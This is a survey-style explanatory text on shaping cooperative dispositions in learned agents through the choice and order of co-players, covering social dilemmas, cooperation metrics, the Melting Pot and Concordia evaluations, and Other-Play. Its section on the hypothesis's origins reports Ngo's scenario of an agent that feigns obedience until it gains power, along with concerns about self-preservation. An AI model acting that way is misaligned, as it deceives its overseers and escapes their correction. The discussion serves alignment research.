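# Staged exposure to other agents as a route to cooperative dispositions in learned agents

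## How agents learn among other agents, and the staged-exposure hypothesis

Staged exposure is a proposal for shaping how artificial agents treat others. An agent that learns a task by trial and error among other agents also learns which ways of treating them bring it more reward. A developer who chooses those other agents, and the order in which the learner meets them, might therefore influence whether it later cooperates with strangers, avoids them or exploits them. The proposal draws on multi-agent reinforcement learning, the field of machine learning that studies several agents learning in one environment, and on comparisons with human evolution and childhood.

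### Policies, rewards and returns

An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. After an action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a game of chess.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the sum in question, the return, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

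G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, while with γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Murphy also reads γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step, which is more useful for two-player games. Other agents do not appear in the formula, and they influence what an agent learns only by affecting its reward.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer or attempts a task, an automatic check or a second model scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) summarises a method in which the second model has learned from human comparisons of answers.

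### Common-interest games and social dilemmas

A co-player is any other agent in the learner's environment, whether ally, rival or neither. A partner is a co-player that receives the same reward as the learner. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward, so nobody can gain at another's expense and the only problem is to coordinate. For example, two drivers meeting on a narrow road both want to pass safely, but they will crash if one has learned to keep left and the other to keep right.

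In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the conditions for two players in terms of four payoffs. Each player earns R when both cooperate and P when both defect. When only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

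The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. These payoffs satisfy every condition, including both greed and fear. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), but if both defect, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and can respond to what happened earlier. Tit-for-tat, a simple policy of this sort, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The learner's total over ten rounds depends heavily on the co-player.

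| Co-player's policy | Learner always cooperates | Learner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 |

Of these three co-players, only tit-for-tat makes cooperation more rewarding than defection. A learner that meets only unconditional cooperators scores highest by exploiting them, which is a problem for anyone hoping to make an agent cooperative by training it among cooperative agents.

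A learner that knows the tenth round is the last can exploit even tit-for-tat by cooperating nine times and then defecting, which earns 32. For this reason, researchers often leave the end of the game uncertain. If γ is the chance of another round, constant cooperation with tit-for-tat earns 3/(1 − γ) on average. The best alternative, when γ is not very small, is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperation does at least as well when γ is 2/3 or more. The co-player's policy and the expected length of the relationship therefore together determine which policy earns the most. Experiments are needed to show whether a learning algorithm finds that policy and how it then behaves with a co-player it has never met.

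### Co-players that learn

A co-player with a fixed policy is, for the learner, simply part of the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best response, which is the policy that earns the most against that co-player. This is harder when the co-player is also learning, because its policy changes. Suppose the learner has found that defecting against a cooperative co-player earns 5 a round. The co-player, which has been earning 0, then learns to defect as well. The learner's reward falls to 1 a round although the rules of the game haven't changed, and its stored experience now reflects the co-player's old policy. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a non-stationary environment. The agents in their 2017 study learned from a store of recent experience, from which older moves dropped out as the co-player changed.

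That study also shows how social behaviour can emerge when no reward is attached to it. In a game called Gathering, two agents collected apples worth one point each. Either could fire a beam at the other, and two hits removed the target from play for a while, but hits earned no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and removals were long, and much less where apples were plentiful. The differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. The experiment varied the supply of apples and the length of removal but not the choice of co-player, so a study of co-players has to hold the rest of the environment constant. Otherwise, researchers may attribute the effects of scarcity to co-players.

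Researchers have two common ways of supplying co-players. In self-play, the co-player is a copy of the learner, so the two improve together. In population play, the co-players come from a set of different policies, which may be fixed or also learning. Either method can give the learner a sequence of problems that nobody specified in advance.

A curriculum is a sequence of tasks chosen to direct learning. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) coined the word autocurriculum for a sequence that learners generate through their own interaction. Their example starts with a solitary player who places black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player learns to line the edge of the board, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the task into Go,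 which has occupied people for millennia.

Competition generates new tasks because each improvement by one player changes the best response of the other. Cooperation also generates new tasks, because solving one dilemma can create another. For example, herders who share a pasture each gain by grazing more animals, until the pasture fails. A rule that punishes overgrazing can solve this, but somebody must take on the burden of enforcing it, and each herder would prefer that somebody else do so.

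An autocurriculum does not guarantee progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the players may cycle through the same three strategies forever, and a learner that forgets how to beat an old strategy can lose to it again later. Leibo and colleagues report that successful self-play systems therefore train against a large and varied set of their own earlier policies as well as the latest one. Developers of these systems already use the choice and timing of co-players as a training tool, though their aim is to make learners better at winning. An autocurriculum also limits the developer's control over the order of challenges, because the learners' interactions produce it. A developer who wants a particular order has to decide which co-players enter the environment and when.

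### Where the hypothesis comes from

An agent's exposure is which co-players it meets in training and when. The staged-exposure hypothesis is that exposure determines whether the agent later cooperates with other agents (including humans), avoids them or exploits them. Avoiding them means ignoring them, keeping away or ending the interaction. Exploiting them means raising its own reward at the expense of a co-player that cooperates or adapts.

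Much of the reasoning comes from *Multi-agent safety* by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), which considers how general intelligence might emerge from a large autocurriculum. Agents that compete for virtual food might learn to communicate, form coalitions and reason about physics, although the reward counts only food. If so, the reward function gives developers little control over the most important things the agents learn. Ngo expected a long phase of such training to fix an agent's "core motivations", and a short final phase on a real task to leave them mostly in place. His example is an agent that learns to amass resources and is then trained as a chief executive. It could drop the old goal, or work out that pretending to obey will serve that goal until it has more power. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it takes one extra inference, while the first requires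 removing a goal that training has reinforced for a very long time.

As a remedy, Ngo proposed that humans, or human avatars, give instructions inside the simulated world during the long phase, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with the agents' existing tendencies, so that following instructions is the only behaviour that is reliably rewarded. Ngo supported the proposal with an analogy to human evolution but reported no experiments.

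One commenter objected that the argument about the chief executive applies equally to the remedy. If agents acquire self-preservation and a desire for resources before training on instructions begins, they may learn to follow instructions because doing so serves those motives. Ngo conceded that the concern was real but replied that timing could make a large difference, since training on the executive's task might start 99% of the way through, and training on instructions only 20% of the way through. Ngo added that 99% was probably an underestimate, because civilisation occupies far less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. These percentages are illustrative guesses. The fraction of training that has passed is arguably the wrong quantity to consider, because an agent could pick up self-preservation in the first 5%. Supporting Ngo's reply would require evidence about when motives form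 and how quickly they become difficult to change.

Another commenter imagined agents that obey because they know disobedience will get them killed, and lose this reason when they leave the simulation. The commenter also noted that if a population obeys a voice from the sky, every member has a reason to climb a tree and shout "bring food". Training would then favour agents that distrust any instruction not in the exact format they are used to.

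Ngo also sketched a version with stages. Training would begin in competitive multi-agent environments, which Ngo took to be the easiest route to general intelligence and the most dangerous. It would then move to large simulations without the competition, then to limited tasks such as games, and finally to answering questions. The plan depends on two guesses, that training in the safer settings is hard mainly at the start and that the agent does not carry dangerous habits forward from the earlier ones. Ngo was unsure of the second, and suggested removing the parts of the network responsible for pursuing goals before each new stage. The staged plan conflicts with the instruction scheme, which assumes that early lessons last, because it needs the lessons learned in competition to fade or be removed. Language models are also trained in roughly the reverse order, with text prediction first and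 action in rich environments later.

Child development supplies a second analogy. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the relevant psychology for AI researchers. Lev Vygotsky held that children first exercise many mental abilities with other people and only later internalize them, as when a child counts aloud with help before counting silently. Jerome Bruner described scaffolding, in which a caretaker gradually helps less and demands more. Michael Tomasello described two large steps in development. At about nine months, a child begins to share a goal with one other person, and at about three years, the child begins to grasp the norms of a group.

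All three accounts describe an ordered process, which makes them attractive here, but they support the staged-exposure hypothesis less than they seem to. Kovač and colleagues are mostly concerned with social skills such as understanding a pointing gesture, and an agent can use such skills to exploit others as well as to help them. Children also bring social motivations to their experience, which a newly initialised network lacks. Brennan and colleagues draw a looser parallel, between the rewards and sanctions through which people acquire norms and the human rewards that "socialize" an agent.

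In a more recent version of the argument, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) observe in *Same Method, Different Task* that a language model trained to predict text has never had anything at stake in the interactions it describes. Cooperation is a problem only for parties whose interests can conflict. They therefore want developers to train agents in mixed-motive environments, where interests partly agree and partly clash. Such environments already exist for evaluating agents. They think common-interest training would not be enough because it removes the temptation to defect.

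Their own pilot does not test this. It placed 540 language-model agents in groups of four that drew on a shared stock for eight periods. Making bankruptcy possible changed the withdrawal plans of agents from two of the three model families, and no agent in any condition planned to take the maximum regardless of the others. But, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge, one agent's withdrawals could not affect another's outcome, so there was nothing to free-ride on. The models' weights also stayed frozen, so no agent learned from its losses. To test the idea properly, the researchers propose comparing frozen models, models that face lasting consequences within an episode, and models that train on such consequences. They would count a human-like mixture of conditional cooperators, free riders and punishers as success. A developer who wants cooperative agents would hardly count the free riders as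 a success, so "shape agents in mixed-motive settings" leaves open which dispositions the agents will acquire.

### Five claims

The hypothesis combines five claims, each of which can be true or false on its own evidence.

1. Kind matters. Agents that differ only in which co-players they met in training later behave differently. This is a kind effect.
2. Order matters. Agents that met the same co-players equally often, but in a different sequence, later behave differently. This is an order effect, and showing it takes a comparison group that met the same co-players in another order or all mixed together.
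3. The result is a disposition. The agent's tendency to cooperate holds with new co-players and in new settings, which takes special tests to tell apart from a habit tied to the co-players of training.
4. The disposition lasts. It survives later training that rewards something else.
5. It extends to humans, even if most or all of the co-players in training were artificial.

The proposals depend on different claims. Ngo's instruction scheme depends on the last three, with obedience in place of cooperation, and on the instructions arriving early enough. The staged plan requires that order matters and that the fourth claim does not hold for whatever agents have learned from competition. The proposal by Downes and colleagues depends on little more than the first claim. Persistence is useful to a developer only if the early lessons were good, since a tendency to exploit might last just as well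 as a tendency to cooperate.

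## What counts as a cooperative disposition and how it is tested

The five claims all concern how an agent treats others after training, so testing them requires a way to recognise a cooperative agent. The simplest measure is the joint score, the total that all players earn. This is not enough, because agents can reach a high joint score for different reasons and then behave differently when they meet someone new. There is also no agreed definition of a cooperative agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a course for people entering the field, presents the formal definition as an open research problem.

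### Four causes of a high joint score

The first possible cause is skill at coordinating. In a common-interest game, a high score shows only that the players worked out who should do what. A cartel needs this skill as much as a rescue team does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns that cooperative competence can help a group exclude others, and that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones.

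In a social dilemma, agents may achieve a high joint score through unconditional cooperation, where each agent cooperates whatever the others do, or through reciprocity, where each cooperates only with those who cooperate. The two behaviors look the same as long as everyone cooperates.

Finally, the developer may have altered the reward function to include the rewards of others. Suppose a learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives the sum of both players' payoffs. It gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does (6 rather than 5, or 5 rather than 2), so this learner faces no dilemma. It will tend to become an unconditional cooperator, but only while the payoffs stay as they are. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rose from 5 to 7, the sum would be highest when exactly one player defected, so the learner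 would do best by defecting against cooperators.

The staged-exposure hypothesis attributes later behaviour to the co-players. If the experimenters also shared rewards among the agents, the shared reward alone could explain the result. Training with partners has the same problem, because partners by definition receive the same reward.

Reciprocity comes closest to what most researchers want. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) write in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent that meets strangers has to cooperate with like-minded ones while resisting exploitation by the rest. An agent that anyone can exploit may also never reach the market. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects most people and companies to prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first.

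### The same score from different policies

The table shows what each policy on the left earns over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0).

| Policy | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Always-defect | 500 | 100 | 104 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 99 | 300 |

Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat each score 300 against their own copy and against each other. They make the same moves in all these games, so watching longer would not tell them apart. They behave differently only against an opponent that defects. Against always-defect, always-cooperate scores 0 and the defector scores 500. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round and scores 99 to the defector's 104.

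Even this table cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Grim trigger would earn the same as tit-for-tat against all three policies, and 300 against its own copy. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a co-player that defects once and then cooperates. Tit-for-tat retaliates once and then cooperates again, while grim trigger keeps defecting.

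### Nice, provokable and forgiving

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) sets out criteria based on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on tit-for-tat. An agent should be nice (it begins by cooperating), provokable (it tries to avoid being exploited) and forgiving (it tries to return to mutual cooperation). Its behaviour should also be simple to understand, so that a co-player can see that it benefits from cooperating.

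They turned these ideas into three measures. In these measures, S(X, Y) is what policy X earns against policy Y, C is a pure cooperator, and D is a pure defector.

- Self-match is S(X, X), which is what the policy earns with its own copy.
- Safety is S(X, D) − S(D, D). A large negative number means that a defector can exploit the policy.
- Incentive is S(C, X) − S(D, X). A positive number means that a co-player earns more by cooperating with X than by defecting.

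Lerer and Peysakhovich tested learned agents in a game called Coins, where two players move around a small board. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table lists their results beneath the values for the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Game and policy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, always-cooperate | 300 | −100 | −200 |
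| Prisoner's Dilemma, always-defect | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat | 300 | −1 | 196 |
| Coins, learned from summed rewards | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Coins, learned from own reward | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Coins, switching agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Coins, grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The agents that learned from summed rewards had the best self-match score and the worst safety score. Lerer and Peysakhovich's own design, the switching agent, learns a cooperative policy and a selfish one in advance. During play, it simulates how much the co-player has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. Once that gain passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the co-player loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again. Grim trigger compared actions instead of gains, so it treated harmless variations as defection, even when playing its own copy, and ended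 up scoring like a pure defector. In games more complex than the Prisoner's Dilemma, a tester should therefore define defection by its effect on rewards. The switching agent shows that reciprocity is possible in such games, but not that exposure produces it, because its designers built the rule in.

Tit-for-tat is only partly forgiving. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident happens or the game ends.

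### Exploitation and avoidance

Detecting exploitation requires both players' rewards and a baseline, such as what they would have earned by cooperating. An agent that always defects against one that always cooperates earns 200 more than that baseline, while its co-player earns 300 less. Two defectors who earn 100 each do not exploit each other, since neither cooperates. Winning at chess is not exploitation either, because chess offers no joint gain.

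An agent can also exploit a co-player that is still learning. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If they go together, the one who prefers that concert earns 2 and the other earns 1. If they split up, neither earns anything. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a player who always chooses Stravinsky, so that a learning co-player is never rewarded for choosing Bach and learns to choose Stravinsky too. The stubborn player then earns 2 a round and the co-player 1, whereas alternating between the concerts would give each an average of 1.5. This is an example of opponent shaping, in which a player chooses its policy for its effect on what the other learns.

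In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cannot avoid the other player or end the interaction. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that in many economic dilemmas the safe choice is to stop trading with the other party and produce everything oneself. This gives up the gains from trade, so the joint score falls, as it does when both players defect. To tell avoidance from mutual defection, researchers need to record how often the agents interact and whether each responds to what the other does.

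### Whether "disposition" adds anything to "policy"

A sceptic could object that "disposition" is only another word for "policy". A policy already specifies how the agent acts on every observation, including those that never came up in training, so once the policy is known, there is nothing left for "disposition" to describe.

This is true in principle, but nobody can inspect the whole policy of a large network. One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories. An agent that trains with a cooperative copy of itself may see only one of them. Always-cooperate and tit-for-tat make the same move after that history but different moves after about half of the others. Anyone who calls the agent a reciprocator is predicting what it will do in cases that training did not cover, and that prediction can be wrong.

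The word "disposition" is therefore useful only as far as predictions based on it succeed. If an agent cooperates with every new co-player in one game but not in a second game, its disposition is limited to the first, and researchers should report that limit. The word also implies nothing about motives. The chief executive in Ngo's example, which obeys only until it has more power, would pass any test that left its incentives unchanged.

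### What each test can show

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. If agents earn much less with each other than with their own copies, their high scores depended on conventions that only the copies share, like keeping left on a narrow road. High cross-play scores don't distinguish unconditional cooperators from tit-for-tat agents, because either type would earn 300 when paired with its own type from another run. The absence of a gap does not indicate cooperation either, because defectors would earn 100 both with their own copies and with each other.

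A tester can choose what the agent faces by using held-out co-players, which the agent never met in training. A useful set contains a cooperator that the agent could exploit, a defector, and a co-player that defects once and then cooperates. The choice heavily affects the result, because a tester who used only unconditional cooperators and looked only at the agent's own score would give the top rank to an agent that always defects.

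A tester can also freeze the agent's policy and train a new agent to find the best response to it. Against always-cooperate, the new agent can learn to defect and earn 500. Against tit-for-tat, it can earn at most 302, by defecting only in the last round. This method can uncover weaknesses the tester did not think of, but failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the new agent may have learned badly. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new agents against fixed ones in Coins, those facing a skilled defector learned very slowly because the defector took the coins before they could. The test also shows only whether others can exploit the agent, not whether the agent exploits others.

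Testing an agent in a new game changes the rules as well as the co-players, so it can separate a general tendency to cooperate from a habit such as collecting only red coins. Language models can take this test because they read and write text in every game, but many small networks cannot, because the observations and actions of one game have no meaning in another. A poor result does not prove that an agent lacks the general tendency, because the agent may not have understood the new game.

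### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a large collection of tests with held-out co-players. Each test combines a substrate, which is the physical part of a game, such as its map, objects and rules, with a background population, which is a group of bots with chosen habits. Agents may train in the substrate without limit, but they don't meet the bots until the test.

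In some scenarios the tested agents outnumber the bots, which shows whether they still cooperate when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In others they are a minority and have to work out the local conventions. A third type fills every position with copies of one policy, which reveals whether that policy relies on others to do a particular job. The main score is the tested agents' average return, usually scaled so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and an agent trained on that same scenario gets 1.

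Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, using both individual rewards and rewards shared across the group. In two of the games, agents from two of the shared-reward versions did about as well in training as their self-interested counterparts, but scored closer to random among unfamiliar bots. They had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But in a game where somebody has to clean a river before anyone's berries will grow, only shared-reward agents did significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues concluded that doing well across all the games would require agents to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the situation.

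The main score does not measure cooperation, however. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 250 scenarios. In those based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which use the same payoffs as the tables above, an agent playing against unconditional cooperators scores highest by always defecting. In one scenario from a game about claiming territory, an agent placed among eight bots that do nothing can earn a very high reward by permanently removing them and taking everything. In one cooking scenario, an agent that acted at random did better than every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them.

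Both teams suggest also measuring what the bots earn. In the 2021 experiments, bots earned more on average when their visitors had trained on shared rewards. Research on dispositions needs this second measure because the main score doesn't show whether a visitor cooperates with the bots or exploits them.

In a contest based on Melting Pot, the organisers tested entries from 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated each entry's abilities by comparing its scores in scenarios that did and did not call for reciprocity, forgiveness and similar behaviour. The leading entries did especially well where no such behaviour was needed, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The organisers reported that the winner used a hand-written policy for particular substrates. The ability estimates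 are uncertain because some kinds of behaviour mattered in only a few scenarios.

### The Concordia evaluation of language models

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to language models. In Concordia, agents state their intended actions in ordinary language, and a game master, also a language model, determines what happens. The scenarios include haggling over fruit, deciding whether to join a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages.

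The results, published in December 2025, come from a contest held in late 2024. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. All the agents used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code that managed its memory and prompts. The contest tested how well agents using this code worked with unfamiliar agents. Because the teams did not train the model, it did not test the effect of exposure.

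Smith and colleagues designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding mutual gains. This largely removes the reward for exploitation that distorts Melting Pot scores. But a capable but entirely selfish agent would also cooperate in these scenarios, so a high score is better evidence of skill than of a cooperative disposition.

On 14 held-out scenarios, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of several demands, including persuasion, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios they had used during development, which suggests they had fitted their agents to those scenarios. Gemma 2 9B is a small model from 2024, so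 the absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems.

In a final cross-play round, the five highest-rated agents and the baseline played one another. Smith and colleagues ranked them by Elo, a rating calculated from the results of pairwise comparisons. The agent that had ranked first on the held-out scenarios, with a rating of 1588, came last of the six with 1433. The agent that had ranked fourth, with 1564, came first with 1561. Under three other ranking methods, the same agent won but the former leader came fourth. The top ratings in the earlier round were close together, so chance may account for part of the change. Even so, an agent that did well with one set of unfamiliar partners did not necessarily do well with another, so researchers who claim to have produced a cooperative disposition should test it with more than one set.

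## Training with copies of oneself: self-play and other-play

Self-play is the simplest kind of exposure, because the learner meets only copies of itself. In common-interest games, it often produces agents that score very highly with their own copies and very badly with other agents, because the other agents lack a convention that the copies share. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of coordinating with an independently trained partner at the first meeting.

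### How self-play settles on a convention

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a simple game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

In self-play, a lever's value to the learner is its payoff multiplied by the probability that the learner's copy chooses it. A newly initialised network spreads its choices almost evenly. Suppose it chooses lever 3 with probability 0.12 and lever 7 with probability 0.10. Lever 3 then earns 0.12 on average and lever 7 earns 0.10, so training makes lever 3 more likely. The copy changes in the same way, which makes lever 3 more valuable still. Eventually both choose lever 3 every time and earn 1, the highest possible reward. A second training run with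 different random starting values may end at lever 7 instead.

Each agent plays a best response to its copy, so nothing looks wrong within either run. Cross-play shows that their choices were accidental, since agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever, but self-play leads them away from it because every other lever pays more.

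For two-player games, researchers calculate the cross-play score of runs A and B as ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)], where J is the expected return and the subscripts show which role each agent takes. In the lever game, the gap between the average self-play and cross-play scores is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

### Hanabi

The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5. The team tries to play each colour in ascending order and scores one point per card, up to 25. A player can use one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Under the usual rules, three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

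Hints are scarce, so good players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. Self-play produces efficient conventions for doing this, but they are often arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. In one pairing that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner, from another training run, took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

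### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, stops agents from relying on distinctions that the game itself doesn't make. It starts from the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling φ of the states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged:

- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), so the same moves have the same consequences.
- R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s), so the rewards are the same.
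- The corresponding equation holds for what each player observes.

For example, if a robot has to reach the centre of a square room, flipping the map vertically leaves the task unchanged as long as "up" and "down" also swap. In Hanabi, any reordering of the five colours is a symmetry, which gives 120 relabellings.

Self-play searches for the pair of policies that maximizes J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximizes the average return over all the relabellings in the set Φ:

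J_OP = average over φ in Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

The learner still plays with a copy of itself, but it has no information about which names the copy uses. The algorithm adds two steps to ordinary self-play.

1. At the start of each episode, draw a random relabelling for each player.
2. Pass each player's observations and actions through its own relabelling.
3. Play the episode and update the policy from the shared reward, as in self-play.

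In Hanabi, a card that is blue for one player may therefore be green for the other. Relabelling the colours for both players has the same effect as relabelling them for one, because applying the same change to everyone leaves the game unchanged.

In the lever game, the symmetries reorder the nine levers that pay 1 and leave the tenth in place. Suppose a policy chooses the tenth lever with probability p. After random relabelling, its partner chooses each of the other nine with probability (1 − p)/9, so the objective is

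J_OP = 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This equals 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1. In the experiment, which used 30 random seeds, Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever both in training and when paired with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues also prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, another developer cannot do better with a different learning rule, and that no other pair of rules with this property earns more. The proof assumes that states and actions have no meaningful labels, such as a red arrow painted on one lever, which might well lead people to choose that lever.

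The Hanabi experiment added Other-Play to SAD, a strong self-play algorithm. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each card was playable, discardable or neither. For each method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents, with three seeds for each of four network designs.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
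| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't reveal the differences in cross-play. Other-Play greatly improved cross-play with almost no loss in self-play score, but the auxiliary task alone improved it slightly more. Hu and colleagues think the task helps because it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about a card. Other-Play helped the simplest networks most.

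Most studies create separate runs by changing only the random seed, whereas independent developers would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters for Other-Play in another cooperative card game, Yokai. They trained 22 versions of the algorithm and discarded the 11 that scored poorly in self-play. Pairs of agents from the same version scored 4.89 on average, and pairs from different versions scored 4.85. Changing the seed was therefore a fair substitute for writing different code, though the result covers one game and only versions that trained well.

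### What relabelling leaves unsolved

A developer has to give Other-Play the game's symmetries in advance. If the game has none, Φ contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, and the objective is the same as in self-play. Suppose the ten levers paid 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and so on. No two levers would be interchangeable, but agents could still settle on different ones by accident, because any match is better than a mismatch. Even a developer who knows every symmetry may get several best policies that are incompatible with one another, as Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) note in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*.

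Some private conventions also treat all the labels alike, so shuffling the labels cannot disrupt them. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule no stranger could guess.

Other-Play trains a learner with a copy of itself whose colours or levers have been renamed, so it changes the kind of exposure without adding a new co-player. In Hanabi, this change had a large effect, raising the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 with the same algorithm and reward. The experiment doesn't test whether the order of exposure matters, because the relabellings occur at random throughout training.

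Other-Play fixed a failure of coordination between agents that had no reason to defect. It did not address motives to defect, so its success is not evidence of a cooperative disposition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping the names "cooperate" and "defect" changes the payoffs, so the swap is not a symmetry. Without a symmetry to use, Other-Play reduces to self-play, whose results in social dilemmas depend on factors other than symmetry.

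### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, removed the need to supply symmetries. Their method changes how an agent interprets its partner's earlier actions. They explain it with a small game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light with no penalty, leave it off, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal (−5), or end the game (+1). Bob can guess (+10 if right, −10 if wrong) or stop (+0.5). Alice and Bob share all rewards.

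Self-play agents learn to signal with the light and score 10 when paired with their own copies. In some runs "on" means cat and in others dog, so agents from separate runs score 10 in about half of the pairings and −10 in the rest. Removing the barrier always scores 5, which is 10 minus a penalty of 5.

When choosing an action, an off-belief learner assumes that everyone has so far followed a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. Under the first assumption, Bob learns nothing from the light, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he stops for 0.5. If the barrier is gone, Bob can see the animal and guesses correctly. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes the barrier.

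Both assumptions are necessary. An agent that learned only the best response to a random partner would expect Bob not to use the information, so when playing as Alice it would end the game for a reward of 1.

In general, let Q(a | h) be the expected return from action a after history h, if everyone followed π₀ before that point and follows π₁ afterwards. The new policy chooses actions with probability

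π₁(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(a | h)/T)

where a small T means that the best action is almost certain. Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. One can see why by working backwards. At the last move, π₀ fixes what the player believes and no future moves remain, so the values of the actions are settled. That settles the move before it, and so on to the first. In self-play, by contrast, what a signal means depends on the policy that the agents are still learning.

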